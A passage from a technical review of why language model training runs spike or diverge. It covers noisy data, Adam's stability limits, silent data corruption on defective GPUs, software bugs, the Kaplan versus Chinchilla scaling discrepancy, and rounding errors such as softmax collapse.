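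Deeper models were much more vulnerable, while wider ones were only slightly more so. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion weights diverged in three of 20 runs with just 5 per cent noise, and in none of 20 on clean text. This result is weak by itself, because if noise had no effect, all three failures would still fall in the noisy group about one time in nine. The steady rise in failures as the researchers added more noise is better evidence.

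Many individual outcomes still depended on chance. Zhang and colleagues show four runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights, each with 15 per cent noise, that differed only in their seeds. Two diverged, one spiked and recovered, and one trained smoothly.

The study also offers a way to tell bad data from an excessive learning rate, another common cause of divergence. It relies on *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each token should draw on earlier ones. For tokens i and j, the model computes two lists of d numbers, a query q_i and a key k_j, and combines them into an attention logit:

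z_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

If one attention logit is far larger than the others, softmax gives nearly all the attention to a single token and training can become unstable. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman et al., 2023) found that high learning rates make these logits grow, and that a maximum logit above a certain level early in training predicts divergence.

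Zhang and colleagues reproduced this result. When the learning rate was too high, settings in which some runs diverged had maximum attention logits above about 4,000 at step 1,000. When the data was noisy, the threshold was only about 1,800, and no run reached 4,000 even when all 20 seeds failed. The weights were also smaller than in the runs with high learning rates. Both thresholds held for several model sizes, but they depend on the step at which the logits are measured. Wortsman and colleagues had set a threshold of 10,000 at step 2,000. An engineer 200,000 steps into a run would need to recalibrate any of these thresholds before using it.

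A standard remedy, *QK-layernorm*, which rescales queries and keys before the model multiplies them, prevented every divergence even with 70 per cent noise, though clean data still gave a better model. The noise in these experiments was artificial and mostly far more abundant than what is likely to remain in a modern training set after filtering. The study therefore shows that bad data can destabilise training but provides little evidence of how often it does.

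### How Adam can cause a spike

Bai and colleagues found that Adam can produce spikes without any unusual data. Their simplest example has one weight θ and the loss ½λθ². Here λ is the *curvature*, which measures how quickly the slope changes as θ moves. The minimum is at θ = 0 and the gradient is λθ, so a step of ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η gives:

new θ = θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ

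If ηλ is between 0 and 2, the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, and θ moves closer to the minimum with every step. If ηλ is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it on the other side.

Adam divides each step by √v, where v is its running average of squared gradients. Leaving aside its other average, m, training is therefore stable only if:

ηλ/√v < 2

The average m dampens oscillations, which raises the limit. If a share β₁ of m carries over from each step to the next, the limit becomes 2(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), which is 38 at the usual β₁ of 0.9. When Bai and colleagues ran the example with λ = 1 and many different learning rates, the loss spiked each time η/√v reached about 38. With a learning rate of 0.01, that happens when √v falls to about 0.00026.

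The reason it falls so far lies in how Adam updates v from the current gradient g:

new v = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

When training goes well, the gradient shrinks, v shrinks with it, and the steps become larger relative to the gradient. Eventually they exceed the stability limit and begin to overshoot. The gradient then grows again, but β₂ is usually close to 1, so the new gradients have little weight in the average at first and v keeps falling. The overshooting gets worse until the gradients are large enough to dominate the average. Then v rises quickly, the steps shorten and the loss comes back down.

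In one run with β₂ = 0.99, the steps crossed the limit at step 782, but v did not start to rise until step 845. In between, √v fell by roughly another quarter. With β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, v responded almost at once, and the loss only wobbled. For this example without m, Bai and colleagues also proved that none of the common learning-rate decay schedules they considered can keep training stable throughout if β₂ is close enough to 1.

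A real network has many weights, and its curvature differs from one direction to another. The loss rises only if a step goes in a direction that curves too sharply. Bai and colleagues therefore measured the curvature along the gradient, after adjusting it for Adam's scaling:

λ_grad = (gᵀHg) / (gᵀg)

H is the adjusted matrix of second derivatives, and training risks a spike when λ_grad, the curvature of H along the gradient, exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. In a small network trained to fit a curve, the largest curvature in any direction exceeded this limit at ten steps, but the loss spiked only seven times, each time when λ_grad also exceeded it. In another small network, the largest curvature crossed the limit five steps before λ_grad did, and the spike began only when λ_grad crossed. Increasing the small constant in Adam's denominator at that step prevented the spike.

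The researchers then trained a language model with about 10 million weights, whose loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, v in some layers was multiplied by about 0.999 at each step, as expected if β₂ was 0.999 and the current gradients had no effect on v. λ_grad was noisy from batch to batch, so the researchers used its lowest value over three consecutive steps, which exceeded the limit at all seven spikes and nowhere else. This test diagnoses spikes well but can't quite forecast them, because the three steps include the one after the step being tested.

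Lowering β₂ is the more convincing test because it changes the suspected cause. It reduced the spikes in this model and in a 187-million-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers only the one-weight example, and that in large models the shape of the loss and Adam's averages probably act together.

Slow averages probably don't fully explain the K2 Team's spikes, because K2-Horizon already used a β₂ of 0.95, which makes old gradients fade from v about 50 times as fast as Adam's default of 0.999 does. Measuring λ_grad directly would help, but Bai and colleagues found this too demanding for models much larger than 200 million weights.

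### Reproducing the spikes of large models in small ones

Because experiments on full-size runs are expensive, researchers often try to provoke the same failures in small models by raising the learning rate. In this way, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced two problems seen in large models, runaway attention logits and runaway output logits. The K2-Horizon runs provide some evidence that the learning rate also matters at full scale. Only the smallest model's learning rate fell throughout training, and 91 per cent of its spike episodes came in the first 40 per cent of the run. The other models kept the peak rate to the end, and between 43 and 67 per cent of their episodes came in the first 40 per cent. The K2 Team suspects that the constant rate kept the spikes going, although the smallest model also differed in size and vocabulary.

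Small models, however, need very high learning rates to produce spikes. The K2 Team found that the best learning rate falls roughly with the square root of the number of weights. If its figures extend to a model with 162 million weights, the best rate for that model would be about 0.002. Chen and colleagues used rates between 0.1 and 0.3 to produce rapid spikes at this size.

The spikes also depended on a small design choice in the *RMSNorm* layers, which many networks use to rescale activations to a standard size. These layers are often followed by a learned multiplier for each channel. Chen and colleagues trained five pairs of models that differed only in whether they had these multipliers. All five models without them spiked, while the other five trained smoothly. Models with the multipliers could still fail much later, in slow divergences that the researchers traced to rounding.

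Chen and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to spikes that arise naturally in larger models. Zhang and colleagues found that depth had a strong effect, so a shallow model may also lack a weakness that a deep one has. Researchers can use a small model to show that a mechanism can produce spikes, but to find out whether it caused a particular spike in a large run, they need to look for the same signs in that run, such as growing logits or a shrinking v.

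### Whether the gradient norm gives a warning

The gradient norm seems an obvious thing to watch for early warning of a loss spike. *SPAM*, which proposes a modified version of Adam, reports gradients up to 1,000 times their typical size during language model training. The OLMo 2 team, which trained a family of open language models, observed that gradient spikes often came before loss spikes.

The K2 Team found much less warning. It modelled the probability that a spike would begin at a given step, allowing for how recently the run had spiked or restarted. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the gradient norm over the previous ten steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in the first phase of the largest model's training and by 1.8 in the second. The norm between 11 and 100 steps earlier did not measurably help predict a spike. The team suspects that even the rise in the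 last ten steps may be the beginning of the spike itself.

Alarms based on these odds would nearly always be false. The first phase had 267 spike episodes in at least 210,000 steps, so a spike began on at most about one step in 800. A rise of two standard deviations would multiply the odds by about 3.6, but the chance of a spike starting at any one step would still be below 0.5 per cent. The cap on the gradient norm is no better as a signal, because it took effect on about 1.5 per cent of steps in that phase, or more than ten times for every spike episode.

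The two teams' findings are compatible. Most loss spikes may follow a surge in the gradient even if most surges are harmless, and a surge only a few steps before a spike leaves engineers little time to act.

Another approach is to limit the damage without waiting for a diagnosis. *AdaGC* attributes spikes to several causes that usually act together, including odd data, hardware faults, rounding and poor settings. Its method caps the gradient of each block of weights in proportion to that block's recent gradients, instead of applying the usual single cap to the whole network. This is meant to keep abnormal gradients out of Adam's averages, whatever their cause. In tests on three language models with up to about 10 billion weights, the method eliminated the spikes. It would help an engineer who needs to finish a run, but it could also prevent a spike that would have led them to a faulty processor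 or a bug in the code.

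## Checking for faulty hardware, software bugs and flawed set-ups

A loss spike that returns in some replays but not others may come from a faulty processor. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, where engineers started ten training runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in the first two runs, did not spike in the next two, and then spiked in four of the later runs at completely different steps. The engineers stopped training, took the suspect machines offline and found a defective GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of processor that performs most of the computation in training).

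An irregular pattern like this is only a hint of faulty hardware, because small rounding differences can also determine whether a fragile model's loss spikes. To check for a fault, engineers repeat the same computation on a different machine and compare the results.

### Repeating a computation exactly

Faulty hardware can return a wrong number without any error message, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites early figures from two large projects. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, a count that leaves out any corruption nobody noticed. Google estimated that it occurred every week or two while Gemini was training.

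A healthy processor returns exactly the same bits whenever it performs the same operations on the same numbers in the same order. If engineers fix the seeds, the software and the order in which processors add numbers, any difference between two machines' results is a sign of a fault. At ByteDance, this method, called *deterministic training*, changed the time per step by less than 0.01 per cent and cut debugging time by 70 per cent.

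Replaying the training step works better than a general hardware test. Zheng and colleagues found that standard stress tests missed more than 60 per cent of defective GPUs, because the errors depended on the operation, the number format and the input values. One GPU multiplied FP32 matrices wrongly only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. Among the 23 defective GPUs in the study, the share of replays that produced an error ranged from 100 per cent to one in 100 million, so a single clean replay doesn't prove that a GPU is sound. Testing GPUs only when they are new would miss most faults, because only a quarter showed up before the GPUs went into service and about 40 per cent appeared around a year later.

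Repeating the run on a smaller cluster would be cheaper but can be misleading. The ByteDance engineers found that the loss differed more between runs on 64 and 128 healthy GPUs than between runs on healthy and faulty hardware at the same scale. The software divides and combines the work differently at each scale, which changes the results slightly.

### What real faults do to a model

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 faulty *nodes* (servers with several processors each) from a cloud provider. The nodes had failed the provider's tests, which include a short training run whose outputs must match known correct values. Some had passed these tests at first and failed only after customers had trained models on them.

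The researchers paired each faulty node with a healthy one and trained identical models on both. They used a compiler that fixed the order of operations, and confirmed that all the healthy nodes gave identical results. Because errors build up during training, they also used the healthy node to correct the faulty one at different intervals. This let them separate the errors in a single calculation from the effects of those errors on one training step and on a whole run.

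| When the healthy node corrected the faulty one | Result |
|---|---|
| After every attention block and every feed-forward block (which processes each token separately) | Errors on 12 of the 15 nodes. On the worst node, about 2.9 per cent of the values from attention were wrong, some by a factor of more than 100 |
| After every training step | A gradient error of at most 5.1 per cent of the size of the correct gradient |
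| Never | Almost identical loss in training from scratch, but different weights. Loss spikes in some fine-tuning runs |

The weights drifted apart at similar rates on most nodes, even though some nodes made errors far more often than others. One node made no errors for 450 steps, and then its model quickly began to drift too. An error therefore seems to start the divergence, and ordinary training then amplifies it, much as it amplifies a single changed bit in the initial weights.

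Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On most faulty nodes, the fine-tuned model was about as accurate as the one from a healthy node, and the two models' answers differed no more often than those of two models trained with different seeds. On the reading test CosmosQA, however, the loss spiked on several nodes. It usually recovered, but on one node the spike came near the end of training, and the final model got every test question wrong, while the model from the healthy node got 91 per cent right.

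A normal loss curve is poor evidence of healthy hardware, because one node regularly produced wrong values and gradients while its loss matched that of the healthy node. The study can't show how often such faults cause spikes in large runs, since its runs from scratch were fairly short and none spiked. Each model also ran entirely on one faulty node, which makes the effects easier to see than in a cluster of thousands of nodes.

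### Why measuring a fault can hide it

Some faults become rarer when researchers look for them more closely. One node that Ma and colleagues tested made very few errors in 4,000 steps when they corrected it after every block, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they corrected it only once per step. The three nodes that made no errors under the closest checking produced some wrong gradients under the lighter checking. This is probably because frequent comparisons leave the processors idle more of the time, and some defects cause errors only under heavy load.

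Zheng and colleagues saw the same effect in two defective GPUs, whose error rates fell when the engineers recorded intermediate results. The recording also caused failures that had not occurred in the original run. Programmers call a bug that changes or disappears under inspection a *Heisenbug*.

Comparing the output of every operation made training take nearly eight times as long, while checking only the data that processors exchanged added about 4 per cent to training time. ByteDance therefore begins with a light check. Its system divides the cluster into two groups, gives both the same batch and compares short codes computed from their results. Once the system has found the part of the cluster whose results differ, engineers remove those machines and resume training. To find the defective GPU, they then compare every intermediate result from the removed machines with those of a healthy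 group. The company has used this system in 40 incidents.

### Which faults do lasting damage

Real faults are hard to control, so researchers also create artificial ones. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped single bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training small language models on one GPU. A BF16 number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a few bits for its digits. Only flips in the exponent did measurable harm. Flipping exponent bit j, counting from zero, multiplies or divides the number by 2^(2^j), so a flip in bit 5 changes it by a factor of about four billion.

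The damage also depended on when the fault occurred. Each training step has a *forward pass*, which computes the loss, and a *backward pass*, which computes the gradients. Faults in the forward pass mostly caused small spikes that vanished at once. Faults in the backward pass did more lasting harm, because the wrong gradients changed the weights and entered Adam's averages. Capping the gradient norm prevented the worst failures. Without a cap, one corrupted gradient could make Adam's average of squared gradients infinite, which reduced its steps to zero, so the affected weights stopped learning. However, capping multiplies the gradient by the cap divided by the norm, so if the norm is infinite, the gradient is multiplied by zero and the whole batch is wasted.

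Altenbernd and colleagues then tested whether recomputing a step would help. They repeated a step whenever the size of Adam's updates changed suddenly. In a model with 60 million weights, faults about every 100 steps raised the loss after 10,000 steps from 3.50 to 3.61, and recomputation brought it back to 3.50. It also restored the normal loss in models with 350 million and 1.3 billion weights. Each uncorrected fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps, while the monitoring slowed training by only about 1 per cent. However, the researchers switched the fault off during the repeat, so they were in effect recomputing on healthy hardware. A real defective GPU might make the same mistake again, so it is safer to repeat the step on a second machine.

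Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainSDC* that some faults in the forward pass also do lasting damage. They corrupted one component's output at a time and compared the loss with that of several clean runs. Faults in attention's queries and keys hardly changed the loss at first but left the largest differences at the end. Faults in the feed-forward blocks, or in the values that attention passes between tokens, caused bigger jumps that faded. Softmax hides the size of an error in a query or key, but the model still attends to the wrong tokens and learns from them.

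Altenbernd and colleagues may have missed this damage because their measurement was less sensitive. Their clean runs with different seeds varied by about 0.006 in final loss, while the clean runs in *TrainSDC* ended within 0.0005 of each other.

To protect training, Xia and colleagues compute the queries and keys twice and monitor other parts of the forward pass for unusual changes in size. If a check raises an alarm, they rerun the whole step without the fault. They also multiply the loss by a large power of two before the backward pass and then divide the gradients by the same number, so that a flipped bit is more likely to shrink a gradient than enlarge it. In two models with about 0.6 billion and 1 billion weights, these measures kept the final loss within 0.001 of that of a run without faults, even when the faults made unprotected training diverge. They slowed training by 1.7 to 6.8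 per cent.

### Changing the software

If a fault recurs when the program runs on another machine, engineers check the software. The obvious test is to replace one component at a time, but it works only if they think of the right component. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance run on about a thousand GPUs in which a gradient norm alarm went off after 3,000 steps. Engineers spent five days changing settings and swapping GPU programs without finding the cause.

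The cause was a *race condition*, a bug whose effect depends on which of two operations finishes first, so it can come and go like a hardware fault. The bug was in the code that computes gradients for the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token. It corrupted a few rows of the table when rare patterns of tokens occurred.

OpGuard, the tool that Zhou and colleagues built, compares a suspect run with a correct one and finds the first operation whose results differ by even one bit. In this case the corruption began at step 3,080, when the losses of the two runs were still identical. One step later they differed by only 0.00001, too little to see by comparing loss curves.

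When researchers have no correct version of the same computation for an exact comparison, they can use an older model as a rougher reference. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how Hugging Face did this while training SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights. For two days, nothing in the logs looked wrong. After about a trillion tokens, the loss was still falling and the scores were still rising, but too slowly. SmolLM3 scored worse than its predecessor SmolLM2 had at the same point, although SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion weights and worse training data.

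The team had already tested the new design and the new data separately, so the main untested difference was *tensor parallelism*, which splits each layer of a network across several GPUs. SmolLM2 had fitted on one GPU and didn't need it. The team trained a 1.7-billion-weight model with the new set-up, once with tensor parallelism and once without, and the model trained with tensor parallelism did worse throughout.

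The team found the bug by comparing the weights. Every GPU had used the same seed, so parts of a layer that should have started with independent random weights started with correlated ones. When the team gave each GPU its own seed, the split and unsplit versions matched. The team found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the poor scores, but had to start the run again. The lost trillion tokens were about an eleventh of the planned training, or roughly 25,000 GPU-hours if the run's speed was steady.

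The earlier tests at 3 billion weights had not exposed the bug because they all contained it, so comparisons among them looked sensible. The bug may also have influenced the choice of optimizer. The team chose a version of Adam after two alternatives to Adam diverged more often at that size. Hugging Face suspects that the bug contributed to these failures but has not confirmed it.

Replacing software can also create an anomaly. Before the run that exposed the bug, the same team had replaced the program that supplies training text because the old one slowed training, and the loss then became noisier. The new program read long documents straight through, so one poor file could fill a whole batch. Shuffling the text more finely made the loss curve smooth again.

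### A flawed set-up that looked like a law

A flaw in an experiment's design is harder to find, because the hardware and software may both work as intended. The best-known example concerns how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so if the best model size grows in proportion to C^a, the best amount of text grows in proportion to C^(1−a).

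Kaplan and colleagues estimated a, the exponent relating the best model size to the amount of computation, at 0.73 in 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 0.50 in 2022, in their work on a model called Chinchilla. With 100 times as much computation, the best model would be about 29 times larger and trained on 3.5 times as much text by Kaplan's estimate, but ten times larger and trained on ten times as much text by the Chinchilla estimate. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens, but by the Chinchilla estimate a model of that size should have had 3.7 trillion.

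Chinchilla outperformed larger models trained with similar amounts of computation. This showed that the newer advice was better, but not why the two estimates differed. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule, because Kaplan's team had not matched the decay of the learning rate to the length of each run. Two studies in 2024 tested and rejected this explanation.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap to how Kaplan's team counted weights. The team had left out the embedding table, which makes up much of a small model but little of a large one. From the sizes of the Chinchilla models, Pearce and Song estimated:

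total weights = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

Here N is the number of weights outside the table. The table adds about 4.7 million weights when N is one million, but only about 47 million when N is one billion. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula for the loss to calculate the exponent that Kaplan's team would have found with its own counting method and smaller models, and got a value between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and analysed the same runs both ways. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted the table's weights and 0.74 when they left them out.

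In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected the set-up in stages. They trained models of up to 901 million weights on two collections of web text, in more than 900 runs.

| Set-up | Exponent a, RefinedWeb | Exponent a, OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.864 |
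| Also counting the output layer | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Also matching learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size instead, with no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The *warm-up* is the opening stretch of training, in which the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan's team gave every model the same 3,000-step warm-up, so small models needed extra text to get past it. The team's fixed batch size was also too large for small models, which took only a few hundred steps in total. Both choices made small models seem to need more text than they did, which exaggerated how fast the best model size grows with compute. Matching the learning-rate decay made little difference, and the last set-up reached the Chinchilla exponent without any decay.

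In the reproduction of Kaplan's result, which used the flawed set-up, a straight line on logarithmic axes explained at least 99.8 per cent of the variation on both collections of text, about as much as in the corrected version. Neither the close fit nor the repeat on different text revealed the flaw, because the same design choices had affected every point.

The two studies disagree about how much the counting mattered. Pearce and Song consider it the main cause and the other differences minor. In the experiments by Porian and colleagues, it explains less than half of the gap, while the warm-up and the tuning each account for about 0.1. Part of the disagreement arises because the studies started from different figures. Pearce and Song set out to explain Kaplan's 0.73, which already included a correction for batch size, while Porian and colleagues started from the uncorrected 0.88.

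That doesn't settle the role of the warm-up, which Pearce and Song did not need to reach an exponent of 0.73. Porian and colleagues have stronger evidence about the warm-up, because they changed it directly and used about a thousand times as much computation as Pearce and Song. Pearce and Song's tests do support the importance of tuning, since using one learning rate for all their models raised the exponent from 0.49 to 0.58.

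Researchers are still revising the formula behind the Chinchilla estimate. *Skaling* (2026) uses that formula's exponents but links model size and data the way Kaplan's formula did. On one full set of results, the new formula cut the error in extrapolating to other model sizes by about two-thirds.

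## Checking whether rounding errors cause the effect

An anomaly that recurs on working hardware with correct code may still come from rounding errors. To check, researchers repeat the run at higher precision, usually FP32 instead of BF16 or FP64 instead of FP32, and see whether the anomaly disappears. FP64 keeps about 16 significant digits, but training a large model entirely in FP64 would be far too slow. Researchers therefore often raise the precision of only the calculation they suspect, which also helps them locate the error.

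A single run without a spike at higher precision is weak evidence that rounding errors caused the original spike, because any change in the rounding may be enough to prevent a spike in a fragile model. A convincing test requires repeating the comparison with several seeds, or freezing the model and computing the same step at both precisions.

### Slingshot spikes

*The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak, Littwin and colleagues, 2022) describes a cycle in small networks trained long after they had fitted their training examples perfectly. The weights of the last layer grew quickly, the loss spiked, the weights levelled off, and the growth began again. One network, which learned division modulo a prime number, did well on its training examples after about 300 steps but began to improve on unseen examples only after 100,000. When the researchers did nothing to keep the weights small, this delayed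 improvement (grokking) happened almost only when the spikes did.

Thilak and colleagues attributed the spikes to adaptive optimizers. The spikes occurred with Adam and two close relatives but not with ordinary gradient descent, and the curvature of the loss peaked around each one. They suggested that the weights grow until the loss curves too sharply, and that the next step then moves them far away. They predicted that a larger constant in Adam's denominator would prevent this. When they raised the constant from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵, the network had no spikes and didn't grok within 500,000 steps. However, the constant also limits how much Adam can amplify a tiny gradient, so raising it would prevent spikes caused by oversized steps, whatever made the steps too large.

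### How softmax collapse happens

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found a rounding error in networks of this kind and named it *softmax collapse*. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still lower the loss by scaling up all its logits. This widens the gap between the correct logit and the others, making the network more confident without changing any answer.

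To avoid enormous numbers, software subtracts the largest logit from all of them before taking exponentials. The correct answer then contributes e⁰ = 1 to the sum in the softmax formula. If there is one wrong answer and its logit is lower by a margin m, the probability of the correct answer is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

In FP32 the next number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, or about 1.00000012. The wrong answer's term becomes smaller than this gap when:

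e^(−m) < 2⁻²³, or m > 23 ln 2 ≈ 15.9

Computers round to the nearest representable number, so the term is lost only when it is smaller than half the gap, which happens above a margin of 24 ln 2, or about 16.6. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the same threshold for FP32.

Their example has three possible answers with logits of 9, −9 and −9, of which the first is correct. Each wrong answer contributes e⁻¹⁸, or about 0.000000015. The sum should be 1.00000003, but in FP32 it rounds to 1, so the network appears to be completely certain. The gradient for each logit is its probability minus its target, which is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others:

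| Logit | Exact gradient | Gradient in FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (correct) | −0.000000030 | 0 |
| −9 | +0.000000015 | +0.000000015 |
| −9 | +0.000000015 | +0.000000015 |
| Sum | 0 | +0.000000030 |

The gradients of the wrong answers survive because floating-point numbers lie much closer together near 0 than near 1.

Prieto and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 113 and counted the examples affected by softmax collapse. Accuracy on unseen examples stopped improving when the collapse set in, which happened later in FP64 than in FP32. With a small training set, it set in before accuracy had improved at all. Rounding had hidden a real phenomenon, the networks' ability to grok without weight decay, which is a standard method that keeps shrinking the weights. When the researchers replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows more slowly, the networks grokked in settings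 where they previously had not.

### From a missing gradient to a loss spike

*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that softmax collapse triggers the Slingshot spikes as well as stopping learning, which Prieto and colleagues had thought was its only effect.

The last layer has a list of weights W_k for each possible answer k, and it multiplies these by the activations h that it receives, called *features*, to get the logit. The gradient for W_k is (p_k − y_k)h, where y_k is the target. In exact arithmetic these gradients add up to zero over all K answers, so the average of the weight lists, W_G, stays where it is under gradient descent. After softmax collapse they add up to rh, where r is the total probability of the wrong answers. With μ_G as the average of the features, each step then produces a drift:

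change in W_G = −(ηr/K) × μ_G

The features in turn drift opposite to W_G, and each drift strengthens the other. Liu and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, both averages grow exponentially if r changes slowly.

The growth is uneven because examples the network is less certain about move faster. Eventually the margins of some examples fall back below the threshold, and their missing gradients suddenly return. By then Adam's running averages have shrunk along with the gradients, so Adam greatly amplifies the returning ones.

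Liu and colleagues estimated the size of the resulting step for a single weight. They assumed a gradient of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ before the spike and 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ when the signal returns, with 90 per cent of Adam's average m and 95 per cent of v carrying over from one step to the next:

m = 0.9 × 3 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.46 × 10⁻⁸

√v = √(0.95 × (3 × 10⁻⁹)² + 0.05 × (1.19 × 10⁻⁷)²) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁸

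With a learning rate of 0.001 and the usual constant of 10⁻⁸ in the denominator, the weight moves by about 0.0004. In the real network, updates to the last layer clustered around plus and minus 0.0004 at the spike, compared with about 0.00001 before it. These larger changes, made to many weights at once, left the network's predictions no better than guesses.

In the main test, the researchers computed only the loss in FP64 and left the weights in FP32, which eliminated the spikes. Correcting the gradients in FP32 so that they added up to zero again also eliminated the spikes, which is good evidence that the broken sum matters, rather than some other benefit of FP64. The researchers also replaced Adam with ordinary gradient descent once the loss had reached exactly zero, using a learning rate of 100,000 to imitate Adam's amplification. A spike occurred at about the same time as before. The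 spikes therefore require huge steps but not an adaptive optimizer, which would explain why Thilak and colleagues never saw them with gradient descent at ordinary learning rates.

Repeating a run in FP64 can also distinguish spikes caused by rounding errors from spikes with other causes. Liu and colleagues trained a narrow network in FP32 and saw spikes both early and late in training. When they repeated the run in FP64, only the late spikes disappeared. They attribute the early ones to the curvature of the loss.

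Higher precision does not always make training more stable, however. In a language model with 110 million weights, about 4,000 of the roughly 130,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero, yet there were no Slingshot spikes. After 100,000 steps, the average logit reached 183 with the loss computed in FP32 and 498 with FP64. Liu and colleagues think that uneven word frequencies were already making the logits grow, and that the rounding error partly limited that growth.

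### Correcting the formula instead of adding digits

Barron and colleagues removed the error without using a finer number format. Standard software computes the correct answer's gradient as 1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1, which becomes zero as soon as the denominator rounds to 1. They rewrote it as:

−e^(−m) / (1 + e^(−m))

The two expressions are algebraically equal, but the second keeps the small number in the numerator, where it isn't lost to rounding. Replacing the first with the second is a more specific test than switching to FP64, because it changes one calculation and leaves the rounding in the others the same.

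The spikes disappeared. On addition modulo 31, with weight decay, the standard formula reached an average accuracy on unseen examples of 93.3 per cent in BF16, 94.3 per cent in FP32 and 100 per cent in FP64. The corrected formula reached 100 per cent in all three. Each setting had only three to five seeds, and the standard formula's results in BF16 and FP32 varied by 5 to 7 points, so the accuracy figures are weaker evidence than the disappearance of the spikes.

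The difference was much larger when the network was trained without weight decay on a harder task, computing a² + b² modulo 97. Both versions improved together until accuracy reached 61 per cent. The margin then crossed the FP32 threshold, and a spike cut the standard version's accuracy to 23 per cent, while the corrected version reached 85 per cent.

The spikes can also appear to help. On modular division, Liu and colleagues saw accuracy on unseen examples jump with each spike. Barron and colleagues attribute such benefits to a side effect in networks that rescale their activations before the last layer and have no weight decay. Each spike enlarges these networks' weights, so later updates are smaller relative to the weights, which has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

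FP64 has a threshold too, at a margin of about 36.7. When Barron and colleagues lowered Adam's constant, c, to 10⁻¹⁶, margins reached that threshold and the standard formula failed even in FP64. With weight decay, the margin settles near ln(1/c). The default c of 10⁻⁸ gives a margin of 18.4, just past the FP32 threshold, whereas 10⁻⁷ gives 16.1 and the spikes never start. The researchers note that margins this extreme are uncommon in ordinary large-scale training.

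### A relative of grokking that was not one

In 2024 Humayun and colleagues reported that networks trained long after they had fit their examples suddenly became hard to fool with slightly altered images. They called this *delayed robustness* and considered it a form of grokking. Researchers usually search for such images with an attack called PGD, which computes how the loss changes with each pixel (the gradient) and shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. After softmax collapse the gradient is unreliable, so the attack can fail even when a slightly altered image would fool the network.

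In *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026) trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and found delayed robustness in FP32 but not in FP64. They also attacked the FP32 network after scaling down its logits, which gives the attack a usable gradient again, and found the network far less robust than it had seemed.

The FP64 test alone would have misled the researchers on a larger image classifier, a ResNet18. Its logits grew so fast that they also reached the limits of FP64 within a million steps, so higher precision only delayed the apparent robustness. The attack with scaled logits still made the network misclassify images almost every time. An effect that persists in FP64 can therefore still be a rounding effect if the quantity that causes it keeps growing.

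The effect also appeared in networks trained with a squared-error loss, which does not use softmax, so softmax collapse was not the only cause. Van den Beemt and colleagues traced the effect in these networks to Adam's amplification of small gradients, and raising Adam's constant to 10⁻⁴ removed it. Some of the digit networks whose loss had been unstable still kept a little robustness against the stronger attacks. The researchers suspect that these attacks were still too weak, or that the spikes had disabled some neurons and left a simpler network.

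### Language models that fail late

Effects caused by rounding errors can still ruin a real run, since every real run uses rounded numbers. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen and colleagues studied language models that seem to train normally for most of a run and then get steadily worse without recovering. They trained models with 28 million weights on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times as much text as the Chinchilla estimate recommends, and varied only the precision of the output layer, which produces the logits. The table shows how many of five seeds failed at each learning rate. A dash means the paper gives no count.

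| Output layer | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | – | – | – | – | 0 of 5 |
| Multiplication in BF16, weights stored in FP32 | – | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| BF16 throughout | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Before a failure, the logits drift away from zero together. The gradients of the output layer sum to zero over the vocabulary, but Adam rescales each weight separately, so its updates need not sum to zero. The average of the output weights therefore moves, which adds a common amount c to every logit.

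In exact arithmetic this would be harmless, because c cancels out of the softmax formula:

exp(z_i + c) / Σ_j exp(z_j + c) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

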